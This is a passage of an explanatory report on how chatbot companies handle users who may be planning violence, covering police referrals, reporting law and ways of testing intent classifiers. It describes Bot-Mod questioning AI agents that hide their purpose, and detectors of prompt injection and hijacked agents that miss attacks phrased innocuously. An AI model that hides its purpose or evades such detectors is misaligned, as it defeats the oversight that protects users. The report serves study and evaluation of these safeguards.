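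The foundation tested 11 chatbots. Mackenzie Rice, who advises it, described two kinds of scenario to Jankowicz for *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (2026). In some, the user wants information, and the chatbot should notice the risk and withhold some or all of the answer. In others, the user wants to talk about a grievance, and the chatbot must avoid making it worse. The second kind fills a gap in the CCDH test, because refusing to talk to an angry person is a poor way to calm them down.

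It is also harder to score. Rice said that people disagreed about where harm begins, both in the foundation's consultations and among its human judges. A chatbot therefore fails a scenario if a majority of judges fail it. This is a sensible rule, but it treats a narrow vote the same as a unanimous one, and developers most need guidance on the cases where the vote is narrow. Judges can tell whether a chatbot endorsed violence, but because the user is simulated, they cannot tell whether a real person would have left the conversation calmer.

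### Asking the user what they meant

Threat assessors ask people what they meant when it is unclear. A chatbot can do the same, and a harmless user who explains can then get a full answer. In *Moderation by Interrogation*, Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much questions can reveal, although they questioned AI agents rather than people.

Bot-Mod looks for agents with a hidden purpose on a social network for bots. It considers five possible purposes: honest participation, disguised advertising, political persuasion, spam, and attempts to extract information or get others to act. It first assigns each a probability based on the agent's post, then asks the agent up to three set questions. After each answer, a language model calculates how likely an agent with each purpose would be to give that exact wording, and Bot-Mod updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It stops early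 if one purpose is clearly the most probable.

Bot-Mod scored 0.736 on a combined F1 measure of precision and sensitivity, which has a maximum of 1. This was 22% better than the best alternative. On unfamiliar material it scored 0.684, which was 14% better. It also beat systems in which a language model read the answers and judged them itself, probably because an agent can easily write something that sounds innocent. Bot-Mod compares how well each possible purpose explains the answer, which is also a good principle for questioning people.

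The calculation does not carry over to people. It depends on language models being similar enough for one model's probabilities to predict another's wording, and no model resembles a frightened or furious person that closely. An agent with a hidden purpose also has written instructions that stay the same while it answers, whereas a person may not know what they are going to do, and the question may change their mind. Unlike the agent, a person who feels accused may take offence and stop confiding in the chatbot, which then loses its chance to help.

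A user's explanation of why they want information is probably weak evidence of intent. Suppose that 80% of harmless users give a clear, ordinary explanation, and that 50% of those planning violence invent one. An ordinary explanation then multiplies the odds that the user is planning violence by 0.625, and an evasive reply multiplies them by 2.5. Neither changes the odds much when they start at thousands to one against. If the model also lets users see which explanation gets them the information, more of those planning violence will give it.

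The best questions are useful however the user answers. If a man requests his ex-wife's address, asking what he hopes will happen when he sees her gives him a chance to think about it. It also shows the model what kind of help he needs, without implying that the right reply will get him the address. Asking makes little sense when the model would refuse whatever the user said, or when its answer could do no harm.

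### Replies to Tom at three points

In the first week, Tom asks for help with his appeal and keeps talking about Ruth. The model should help him fully. It can help him set out the dates and the evidence that someone else falsified the stock records, and suggest a union or an employment lawyer. If he talks about Ruth every evening, it might ask how he is sleeping and whether he has told anyone else about the dismissal. Many people complain bitterly about a manager after losing a job, so the model has no reason to question his motives.

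In the second week, Tom asks whether home addresses are public, says he understands people who go on a rampage at work, and mentions that he smashed a door. The model should not help him find Ruth's home. If he needs to send legal papers, it can explain that papers about his dismissal normally go to the company or its lawyers, and help him find out where to send them. If Tom is harmless, he loses almost nothing from this reframed answer. The model should also ask, with sincere interest, what he meant about the rampage, because he may have been expressing despair. It should not ignore the remark or respond with a page of warnings.

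By the third week, he has sent Ruth a threatening email and says he has nothing left if Friday goes badly. Then he asks when the office closes that day. The model should now decline and tell him plainly that, after what he has written, it won't help with anything about where Ruth will be. It should ask directly whether he is thinking of hurting her or himself, and give him a crisis line and the emergency number. It should also urge him not to contact her again and to have someone with him on Friday. It should still offer to help him with the hearing. If there really is a hearing, the personnel department can confirm the time and arrange to collect the laptop.

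A phone number may not be enough for Tom. ThroughLine, a crisis-support contractor for OpenAI and Anthropic, is developing something closer to a handover for people who show signs of extremism. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026), it would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referral to mental health services. In April it was still in testing, with no release date. Tom has a personal grievance but no ideology, so a service that admitted only extremists would miss him, much as Prevent missed the Southport attacker.

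Suppose that on Thursday he opens a new chat and asks only for the closing time. Without a note about the earlier chats, the model will probably tell him. If it has one, it could decline, but that would prevent very little because he can find the time on the company's website in a few seconds. The reply could do good only through the direct question and the offer to help him get through Friday.

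## How AI companies decide whether to report a user to the police

A reviewer at the company may also have read Tom's threats against Ruth. If so, the company has to decide whether to call the police, whatever the chatbot tells Tom on Thursday. American law mostly leaves that choice to companies, and in the best-known case the company chose not to call.

### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

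In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged a Canadian user over conversations about gun violence. O'Leary later explained to the Canadian government that human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the police should be told. They found that the user had broken the rules, and OpenAI banned the account. OpenAI did not contact the police because the reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", which was the test for a referral.

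On 10 February 2026 the user killed their mother and half-brother at home and then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, five of them students, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed.

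O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if it found the account today. She also promised the Canadian police a direct contact at the company and said OpenAI would periodically check the thresholds its detection software uses.

The attack came eight months after the ban, so it was not imminent in any ordinary sense. The reviewers may have applied their test correctly, and the test itself may be flawed. The Pittsburgh synagogue gunman planned for about six months. If companies report a user only when violence is imminent, they lose most of the time in which somebody could intervene.

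A report also might not have prevented the shooting, since any police action in June would have needed to still have an effect in February. In October 2026, American authorities charged a man from Washington State with conspiring with the attacker to plan the shooting. If the charge is true, an investigation might have found evidence that never appeared in ChatGPT, though that depends on when the alleged conspiracy began.

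### Dropping target, means and timing

Under its old criteria, OpenAI seems to have looked for a plan with a target, a means and a time. O'Leary says the newer criteria are more flexible, because a user who may soon be violent might not discuss any of the three with a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now also help with difficult cases.

The change brings OpenAI closer to the distinction threat assessors draw between making a threat and posing one. In one way, the old test required more than a threat, since a man can threaten his manager without mentioning a weapon or a date. But threat assessors decide whether someone poses a threat largely from what that person does, and OpenAI's reviewers still see only what the person types. If reviewers report people based on less explicit text, without any new information, they will catch more real cases but also report more harmless people.

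Tumbler Ridge alone cannot show that the old rule was wrong, because it leaves out everyone else whose account looked similar and who hurt nobody. Suppose 30 accounts looked as worrying as this one, and one belonged to a future attacker. Under the invented figures used earlier, an ordinary police visit was justified if the chance that a user would attack was above about 1 in 50, so the police should have visited all 30 users. If there were 3,000 such accounts and still only one future attacker, even a voluntary talk with plain-clothes officers, justified above about 1 in 500, would have done more harm than good. Only OpenAI could count how many accounts looked similar.

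A better argument against the old rule, and one that doesn't depend on the outcome, is that researchers had known for decades that many attackers never state a plan to anyone. Only about one in five of the mass shooters studied by Peterson and colleagues had told somebody about a shooting. OpenAI could have learned this before February 2026, and to some extent it did, since O'Leary dates the work with outside experts to "several months" before her letter.

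If the criteria changed before the shooting, reviewing accounts banned under the old criteria might have identified this one in time. O'Leary mentions no such review. A company that loosens its criteria should review the cases it narrowly decided not to refer, which is much less work than screening everyone again.

After the change, OpenAI's published rule in April 2026 still required an imminent and credible risk. Yet the company says it would now refer an account whose owner carried out an attack eight months later. Reviewers must therefore be reading "imminent" loosely or giving it less weight than the published wording suggests, and users can't tell which.

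### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI built part of its current system after an earlier failure. On New Year's Day 2025, a soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel and shot himself. An OpenAI investigator checked his account only after the police had identified him, and found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives five days before the explosion. The Star reports that the company then set up AutoInvestigator, a channel on its internal messaging system that alerts staff when a user seems to be moving towards something more frightening.

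In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI described the reviewers as a small team trained on its usage policies. Recognising a breach of those policies is a different skill from judging whether somebody is dangerous. In the process OpenAI set out in April 2026, software flagging and an ordinary review still come first. A limited number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm then go to a deeper investigation, which assesses the overall risk before the company notifies the police.

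That investigation resembles structured professional judgement because it uses structured criteria. OpenAI has not published the criteria, so outsiders can't compare them with the HCR-20 or the TRAP-18, or find out whether two of its investigators would usually agree.

OpenAI has a few options short of contacting the police. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the company may tell the parent about signs of acute distress without sharing the conversation. In April it was also preparing a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. A threat assessor would want to involve somebody who knows the person and can visit, and these options come closer to that. But they depend on the user having set them up beforehand, and the trusted contact may well be the intended victim, such as the user's wife.

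In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That is reasonable for people who endanger only themselves, but many attackers were suicidal before they became violent toward others, so a reviewer who classifies a chat as self-harm still needs to check whether the user might also harm someone else.

### What more than 200 referrals could mean

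On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced over 200 referrals in a quarter, along with new restrictions. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself when someone seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If that happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. Constantin reports that all users will get less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking, and teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems.

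Ending a chat stops a conversation that might be making things worse, which is a real danger when a chatbot has begun to agree with a user's grievance. But it also ends the company's only chance to ask what the user means, a drawback the company could easily overlook. People with a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder are tormented by unwanted thoughts of hurting someone they love, and repeatedly seek reassurance that they won't. Software could mistake this for fixation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not define the warning signs it will look for, or give any count of chats ended or accounts paused.

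OpenAI's 200 referrals in three months amount to about one for every four million users, based on the 800 million weekly users The Star reported in March. The figure doesn't show how many referrals were right. If they were as precise as in the invented example, where one remaining account in 113 belonged to a planner, about two of the 200 people referred would have been planning an attack. If half the referrals were right, 100 of those people would have been planning one.

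OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, and cites two news reports. One concerns the Brazilian farmer accused of discussing a plan to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, according to Rijo. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag and ordered to stay away from his son. He denies guilt and no court has decided the case, so although he may have been dangerous, the case is weak evidence that a referral stopped a murder.

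OpenAI publishes more exact counts elsewhere. For the first half of 2026, *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation, which federal law requires, and 28 emergency requests for data from governments. Even allowing for the different periods, OpenAI now seems to approach the police about violence far more often than governments approach OpenAI in an emergency, but it gives no exact count of those reports to the police.

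The first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026, and OpenAI plans another every six months. The company has promised anonymised examples and relevant data but hasn't committed to particular statistics. The most useful statistics would cover whether the police found the user after each referral, whether they found a weapon or a victim who was already afraid, and whether they closed the case as unfounded. OpenAI can't report all of this unless the police tell it what they found, which they could do through the company's new contacts with police forces.

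### Five people whom a company reported

The known cases vary more than the word "referral" suggests.

| Person reported | Reported by | What the user allegedly typed | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida man, 25 | OpenAI | He would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month | Pleaded guilty to three felonies, eight years' probation |
| Brazilian farmer, 36 | OpenAI | Plans to kill his son and attack police officers | 54 days in custody, denies guilt |
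| Man reported to San Francisco police | Anthropic | He had a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights" | No arrest or charge by early September |
| Florida woman, 30 | Anthropic | She would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and had a new gun | Felony charge |
| Man in South Korea | Anthropic | A threat against the company's headquarters | Police visited and found no dangerous materials |

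The Florida man's case is the strongest argument for referrals. After a six-month relationship ended, he told ChatGPT about his jealousy and the places his former girlfriend went, and within weeks he was writing about rape, murder and suicide. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting, says police received two months of his messages in May. One officer thought the messages went beyond venting and showed repeated rehearsal and planning.

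The police then went to see the woman, which OpenAI could not do. She had been so afraid of him that she broke up with him by phone. He had kept contacting her since, using new numbers generated by apps, and she had saved screenshots of many of his harassing and threatening messages. Because the screenshots came from outside the chat, they were independent evidence that could support a case against him. Without them, the police would have had only a frightening document that he could call fantasy.

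Part of what he typed may have been false. He told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer said he owned no guns, according to the Korean article *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. Under the plea deal the court withheld adjudication, which in Florida means that it entered no formal conviction, although CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* calls the outcome a conviction. The plea establishes that he threatened and stalked her, but nobody can know whether he would have killed her.

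He had also named a target, a weapon, a place and a deadline. OpenAI's old criteria would probably have covered his case, so it isn't evidence for the looser criteria.

The two American cases from Anthropic are less clear. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the man reported to the San Francisco police wrote his messages on a Friday afternoon in August, and that Anthropic notified the police the following Tuesday morning and banned him. He told a newspaper that he had been joking. He would say that whether or not it was true, and the absence of a charge doesn't settle it either. If Anthropic thought an attack was imminent, it was slow to report it.

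The Florida woman wrote about the sheriff's office on 26 September and mentioned the gun the next day. Software flagged the messages, a human review team reported them, and deputies arrested her at home. She later said that she uses AI like a "diary", according to the sheriff, quoted in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). The new gun, if it existed, would make the threat far more worrying, and deputies, unlike Claude, could check whether it did.

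Her diary remark is also central to the charge. The Florida statute covers a written threat to carry out a mass shooting if the writer sends or posts it in a way that another person may view. Whether a message to a chatbot meets that condition is much the same question as whether it counts as leakage. The US Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that a person can be punished for a threat only if they at least recklessly disregarded the risk that others would take it as one. A person who thought nobody would read her words could argue that she was not reckless. Because the offence is making a threat, whether or not the person poses one, a verdict either way would not establish whether she meant to attack.

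### What the police received

Police seem to have received an incomplete record in three of these cases. The officer in Florida saw the man's messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains of the same omission. In San Francisco, according to Common Dreams, Anthropic gave the police no transcripts, so officers had to rely on the company's account of how serious the threat was.

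Sending only the relevant part of a conversation is a fair way to protect some of the user's privacy, but privacy is a poor reason to remove ChatGPT's replies. The user's words mean something different if he was adding to a scene ChatGPT suggested than if he volunteered them. In The Star, Tim Marple, formerly of OpenAI's investigations team, gives the less flattering explanation that companies are reluctant to hand over evidence of what their product said. Either motive could lead a company to leave out the replies.

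A useful report would include the user's messages and the model's replies from the passages that caused concern, along with any innocent explanation found elsewhere in the chat. It would also list what the company had been unable to check. Threat assessors include such uncertainties in their own opinions, and an officer deciding whether to knock on a door or break it down especially needs to know them.

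### Threats against the company itself

Anthropic reports more users than the two well-known American cases suggest. Police records show at least nine reports to the San Francisco police in 2026 about threats to its staff or offices, according to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). In five of them, the threat came in a conversation with Claude or with customer support, and the company gave the police identifying details such as names, phone numbers or billing addresses.

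In some of these cases, Anthropic's own security staff doubted the threat. In July, a user told Claude they would bomb the San Francisco office that afternoon. Anthropic filed a report the next day, after the deadline passed without an attack, and an analyst told the police he did not think the threat was credible. In the rifle case, the employee who spoke to officers wanted a record of the incident but wasn't worried for his own safety.

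Other reports look better founded. In June a man in Oklahoma, angry about a refund, wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. A security employee did a background check and found a history of violent crime. The check gave the company information from outside the chat, which reviewers normally lack. The man later said Anthropic had done what it was supposed to do.

When the company is also the target, a missed attack would harm the company itself, while a false alarm would still harm the user. The company would therefore probably report a threat against itself at a lower probability of attack than a threat against strangers. That is understandable. Days after the August messages about the rifle, security guards reportedly stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said an executive would be killed. But a threatened stranger in another city deserves the same threshold, and Anthropic's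 published policies don't specify one for either case. Brinsa makes this complaint about the whole process, saying that the policies describe what the company may do but not who decides, how fast or by what standard.

### What the law allows

The main American statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, generally forbids companies that carry or store people's communications from revealing the contents. One exception allows, but does not require, a company to disclose them to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires immediate disclosure. Congress wrote the act for email, and it is less clear how well it fits conversations with a company's own model.

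That wording makes OpenAI's insistence on "imminent" risk look less arbitrary. When a user has no imminent plans but may pose a danger some months from now, it is harder for a company to say that an emergency requires disclosure without delay. Referring the Tumbler Ridge account to the police in June 2025 might have been wise as threat assessment but still have fit the American exception poorly.

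Anthropic's privacy policy is broader than the emergency exception because it also allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property. A company could rely on other exceptions, such as the user's consent, though few users who accept a privacy policy have probably considered that the company might report them to the police. Another exception, for protecting the company's own rights and property, may cover some of the threats against Anthropic's offices.

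Canada's federal privacy law for businesses also lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. If the person the information is about is alive, the company must then tell them in writing. The law again leaves the company to decide whether to report.

### The therapist's duty to protect

People who think the judgement should not be left to companies often cite a rule for therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, thought he was rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and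 two months later he killed her.

Tarasoff's parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they conclude, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient seriously endangers that person. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The court accepted that violence is difficult to predict and did not require therapists to predict it perfectly. Justice Clark, dissenting, feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that more violence would follow.

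California's legislature later narrowed therapists' duty to protect potential victims, to make the law more certain. A therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, and can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police. Other states differ, and some permit a warning without requiring one. OpenAI's criteria, unlike California's, have moved away from requiring an explicit threat.

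A therapist's duty to protect potential victims applies less clearly to chatbot companies, because it rests on a special relationship in which a trained person examines a patient and can ask to see him again next week. A chatbot company has only a customer who accepted its terms, and perhaps a reviewer who spent five minutes on the chat. But some people now tell chatbots what they once told therapists, and once a reviewer has read an explicit plan to kill a named woman, it is hard to see why the company should have no duty to her.

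The police knew about Poddar, but Tarasoff was still killed, so a duty that ends with a call to the police might have changed nothing in the case that created the duty. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act covers disclosure only to government bodies. If the act applies to chats, a company that wanted to warn a victim directly, as a therapist can, would need another legal ground.

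Courts may now have to decide how much of this applies to AI companies. The government of British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026, accusing them of failing to prevent the Tumbler Ridge shooting although they knew of the conversations. Families of the victims have also sued. OpenAI's leaders have apologised for not notifying the authorities, but an apology does not establish that they had a legal duty to do so. The claims about what the company knew and should have done remain allegations.

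A ruling that rested mainly on what OpenAI learned by screening chats would give AI companies a reason not to screen them. A company that never screened its chats would have nothing to report and might be safer from a lawsuit, although its users and their victims would be worse off.

### Whether to make reporting compulsory

On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, complaining that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police when users indicate a plan to harm someone. ABC News reports that they want people to review high-risk conversations about firearms, and companies to refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. They also ask for a crisis mode that users can't undo by claiming it was role play. Referral to crisis teams is the most promising part of the proposal, because a false alarm does less harm when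 it sends a nurse to someone's home instead of the police. However, the letter relies on cases that ended in deaths, which can't show how many harmless users the same rules would affect.

Marple would go further and have the law require AI companies to report threats, just as it requires banks to report suspicious transactions. He thinks the police, rather than a company's employees, should decide whether a threat is credible. This is reasonable, since the police can learn things that the company can't. But American banks file millions of suspicious-activity reports a year, and Mike German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, warns in The Star that a large number of reports would be of little use to the police unless they were timely, relevant and actionable.

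Sean Zadig, the head of information security at Yahoo, objects on constitutional grounds to a law that would make companies search chats for the government. The companies might become government agents, and courts could then treat their searches as unreasonable and throw out the evidence. Congress dealt with a similar problem over child exploitation by requiring providers to report what they find but not to search for it. The same compromise could work for threats of violence, but it would again reward companies for not looking.

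The civil liberties lawyer Jenin Younes finds the question extraordinarily difficult. She says forcing companies to build a surveillance system is "probably a bridge too far," but she does not dismiss the worry that AI gives people information that could help them commit mass killings. Her objection applies most strongly to companies that do not yet screen chats. OpenAI and Anthropic already do, so for them the dispute is over what happens after a chat is flagged.

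Compulsory reporting would also invite abuse, and hoaxes would be easier the more automatic the reports were. Futurism raised the danger of swatting, in which someone impersonates an enemy and makes violent threats so that armed police will confront that person.

Threat assessment practitioners tend to ask what will happen after the report. Those the journalist Mark Follman interviewed for *Trigger Points* (2022) say they mostly get troubled people help and stay in touch with them, and keep arrest in reserve. Zadig, whose team includes former police officers, wants a report to follow research into where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they seem to have the means to follow through. On that view, a company that forwards a transcript and takes no further action has done only a small part of the job.

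In Zurich, institutions can discuss a case with the police without naming anyone. A similar arrangement might ease the dispute over who should judge. An AI company could describe a worrying chat to a specialist unit without identifying the user. The specialists could say what they would want to know next, and the company would hand over a name only if they thought the case was serious. The police would then have no record of most harmless users. This would be too slow for a threat to attack within the hour, but few difficult cases are that urgent; in the Tumbler Ridge case, there were eight months for such a discussion.

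### Whether to report Tom

By Thursday, Tom has mentioned a target and a day but not a weapon, so a company that required a target, means and timing before reporting a user would not report him.

The company should report Tom that day. The police could quickly resolve much of the doubt that the company can't, because Ruth can produce his threatening email if it exists, and her employer can confirm the hearing with one phone call. The report should include the chatbot's replies. It should also state that Tom may have an innocent reason to ask about Friday, and that nothing in the chats shows he has a gun. Officers who have this information are more likely to phone him first than to arrive with weapons drawn.

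If the local police have no specialist unit and would treat any such report as an armed emergency, the decision is less clear, and it may be better to contact a mental health crisis team where the law allows it. The company would need to find out before Thursday how the police would respond.

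## How to test classifiers that look for dangerous intent

Tom's chats reach a reviewer only if software flags them. Developers decide whether to trust such software by testing it on labelled conversations, and how they choose those conversations often makes a classifier look far better than it will be in use. Most of the examples below come from tests for scams, dishonest employees or attacks on AI systems, but the same faults would mislead anyone testing for violence.

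### Test sets with far too many attacks

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) tested a program that looks for prompt injection, here meaning attempts spread over several messages to talk a model out of its rules. The test set held 10,654 conversations, 588 of them attacks. The program caught 534 of the attacks (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 of the 10,066 harmless conversations (1.20%). So 534 of its 655 flags were correct, a precision of 81.5%.

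Attacks made up 5.5% of that set. If only one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, Bayes' rule would give:

precision = (0.0001 × 0.908) / (0.0001 × 0.908 + 0.9999 × 0.0120) = 0.0000908 / 0.0120896 ≈ 0.75%

In a million conversations, the program would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 12,000 harmless conversations.

| Share of conversations that are attacks | Precision |
|---|---|
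| 5.5% (the test set) | 81.5% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.75% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 13,000 |

The 81.5% is not evidence that the program's patterns are specific enough for production use, though Corll concludes from it that they are. They may be specific enough if a flag only blocks a message and the user can rephrase it.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited 11 evaluations of software that detects when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. In the test sets that mixed attacks with normal activity, attacks made up 16% to 86% of cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

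This is easy to fix, because a tester who knows the sensitivity and the false positive rate can calculate the precision at any base rate, as in the table. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can foresee unethical actions, reports precision at a base rate of 8% alongside the share of cases missed. It counts a monitor as informative only if at least 70% of its flags are correct and it misses no more than 25% of cases. A base rate of 8% is much too high for planned violence, and a company that doesn't know its own base rate should publish precision for a range of base rates.

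A company can also check whether its test set resembles real use without knowing which users are dangerous. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes forecasts, registered in advance, of how often each kind of harm would occur after a model's release. When compared with counts from real use, the forecasts were more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous release. Before switching on a violence classifier, a company could use its test set to forecast how many accounts the classifier will flag in the first month. If the forecast is 5,000 and the count is 50,000, the test set did not resemble the company's users.

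### One F1 score, with one false alarm or thirty-nine

Many developers sum up a classifier in a single number called F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) shows how much this score can leave out. The study simulated 51 days at a company with one careless, one disgruntled and one malicious employee. Ten AI models read the company's logs and messages, picked out employees for a closer look, and then gave a verdict on each. The main scores cover only the disgruntled and malicious employees, so they leave out how the models judged the careless one.

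DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each caught both culprits and wrongly accused one innocent person, so each had a precision of 0.667, a sensitivity of 1 and an F1 of 0.80. But before anyone had done anything wrong, DeepSeek had picked out one of 48 innocent employees for a closer look (a false positive rate of 0.021), and Llama had picked out 39 (0.813).

The final F1 doesn't show the difference because Llama's second stage cleared nearly everyone its first stage had flagged. Flynt calls the result "a review system" rather than a detection system. At a chat company, the second stage is often a person reading private conversations, so those 39 false alarms would take up staff time and intrude on users' privacy. The F1 for the first stage alone did show the difference, at 0.80 for DeepSeek and 0.09 for Llama.

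A test with three culprits at one fictional company is too small to rank ten models, but the gap between 1 and 39 is hard to explain by chance. The remedy is to publish the number of false alarms at every stage.

F1 also depends on the base rate. Corll's program scored 0.86 on its test set, but at a base rate of one attack in 10,000, the same program would score about 0.015.

The innocent person whom both models accused was an employee named Chris. His malicious colleague had tricked him over the phone and then logged in to his account. All ten models connected the call to the login, but eight still treated Chris as a suspect. The other two, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, cleared him because his own normal sessions had continued that day from his usual device.

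A violence classifier could wrongly flag a woman as dangerous because she describes her former partner's threats and his gun. It could also wrongly flag someone whose account an enemy has used to get him into trouble. Testers should therefore label whether a conversation contains any danger and, if so, who is dangerous.

### Harmless chats that nobody would mistake for a threat

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, built a classifier that uses a language model's internal signals while the model processes a prompt. It raised no false alarms on coding tasks or school mathematics, but it wrongly flagged 2.9% to 6.1% of a set of general instructions, depending on the model. The average false alarm rate across seven sets of harmless prompts was just over 1%, but obviously harmless prompts, such as fractions problems, lower that average.

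*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* tests a scam detector on 76 harmless conversations that resemble scams, which were included to make the test harder. They open with, for example, a recruiter's message or a relative who needs money. They contain no links or phone numbers, so the detector had to judge how each conversation developed. Its false positive rate was 6.6% on these conversations, compared with 2.7% on ordinary ones. Two of the five false alarms came from the ten conversations that began with a wrong number. The paper describes 6.6% as a realistic upper bound for use in practice. That is too confident, because with only 76 conversations the true rate could be twice as high, and real people will write things that the test's developers didn't think of.

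Harder negatives can change a detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, as much as a change in base rate does. Abbasi and colleagues calculated precision for one detector at a single threshold, with attacks making up 2% of cases. Precision was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when all were chosen to be difficult.

A comparable set for violence would consist of harmless chats that share their words and subjects with real threats. The examples here are invented.

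| Kind of chat | Example | Why a classifier might flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | A novelist drafts a killer's diary in the first person | It has a target, a weapon and a date |
| News and history | A student asks how a school attacker got his gun | It concerns weapons and a past attack |
| Grief | A father wants the driver who killed his son to die | He states a wish about a named person |
| Anger | A nurse will strangle her manager if the rota changes again | Read literally, it is a threat |
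| Intrusive thoughts | A new mother keeps picturing herself stabbing her baby and is horrified | A victim and a knife come up again and again |
| Victims seeking safety | A woman asks whether her ex-husband could find her new address | A stalker might ask the same thing |

Each kind of harmless example needs dangerous counterparts of similar length and detail, like the matched versions in OpenSafeIntent. In the error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes another safety classifier, the genuine false alarms came mainly from trigger words in innocent contexts, while the genuine misses were mainly harmful requests framed as role play or elaborate fiction. If all the fiction in a test set is harmless, a classifier can score well by treating all fiction as harmless, and it will then miss real plans presented as stories.

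The threatening and harmless conversations in a test set should also come from the same kind of source. Abbasi and colleagues found that in one set of AI-written records, the word "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training records but in fewer than 5% of the attacks. This was one of many traces of the templates used to write the records. A detector that only weighed words had an almost perfect AUC of 0.999 on that set, but an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, on records from a different source. If a test took its threats from court files and its harmless chats from homework, a classifier could likewise score well by recognizing the source.

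Testers then need to weight the false positive rate for each of the six kinds by how common that kind is, because chatbot users write fiction far more often than they write about intrusive thoughts. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) does something similar for harmful requests, multiplying how often a model fails to refuse each kind of request by how common that kind is in a public collection of real chats.

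Test attacks can also be too easy to detect. Corll built most of the 588 attacks from sentences that fit the categories the program looks for. The program caught nothing in two other collections, where the attackers use innocuous language. Corll left these out of the results because spotting such attacks takes a system that understands meaning. That is fair for a simple program, but it means the 90.8% figure covers only attacks with telltale wording. For violence, the equivalent of the excluded attacks is a man who calmly asks about a judge's routine and never threatens anyone.

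### What six cases can prove

The rule of three takes only a few steps to derive. If a test goes wrong with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

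*Beyond Simulations*, a study of the mental health chatbot Ash, found no failures in 600 conversations and so put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.5% (3/600). Only six of those conversations involved suicide risk or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six.

In the other 594 there was nothing to miss. The researchers also tested the AI judge they used to search for such cases, and it too caught six out of six. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%, so it could be missing nearly half of all real cases. Both figures are correct, and a company would naturally prefer to advertise the 0.5%. (Four of the six authors work for Ash's maker, though they published the wide interval too.)

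When a tester measures how often a classifier misses dangerous intent, only real cases count toward the sample size. Showing that the classifier misses fewer than 5% of them takes 60 real cases without a miss, and showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes 300. If one conversation in 10,000 is a real case, a tester who samples at random would have to read about three million conversations to find 300.

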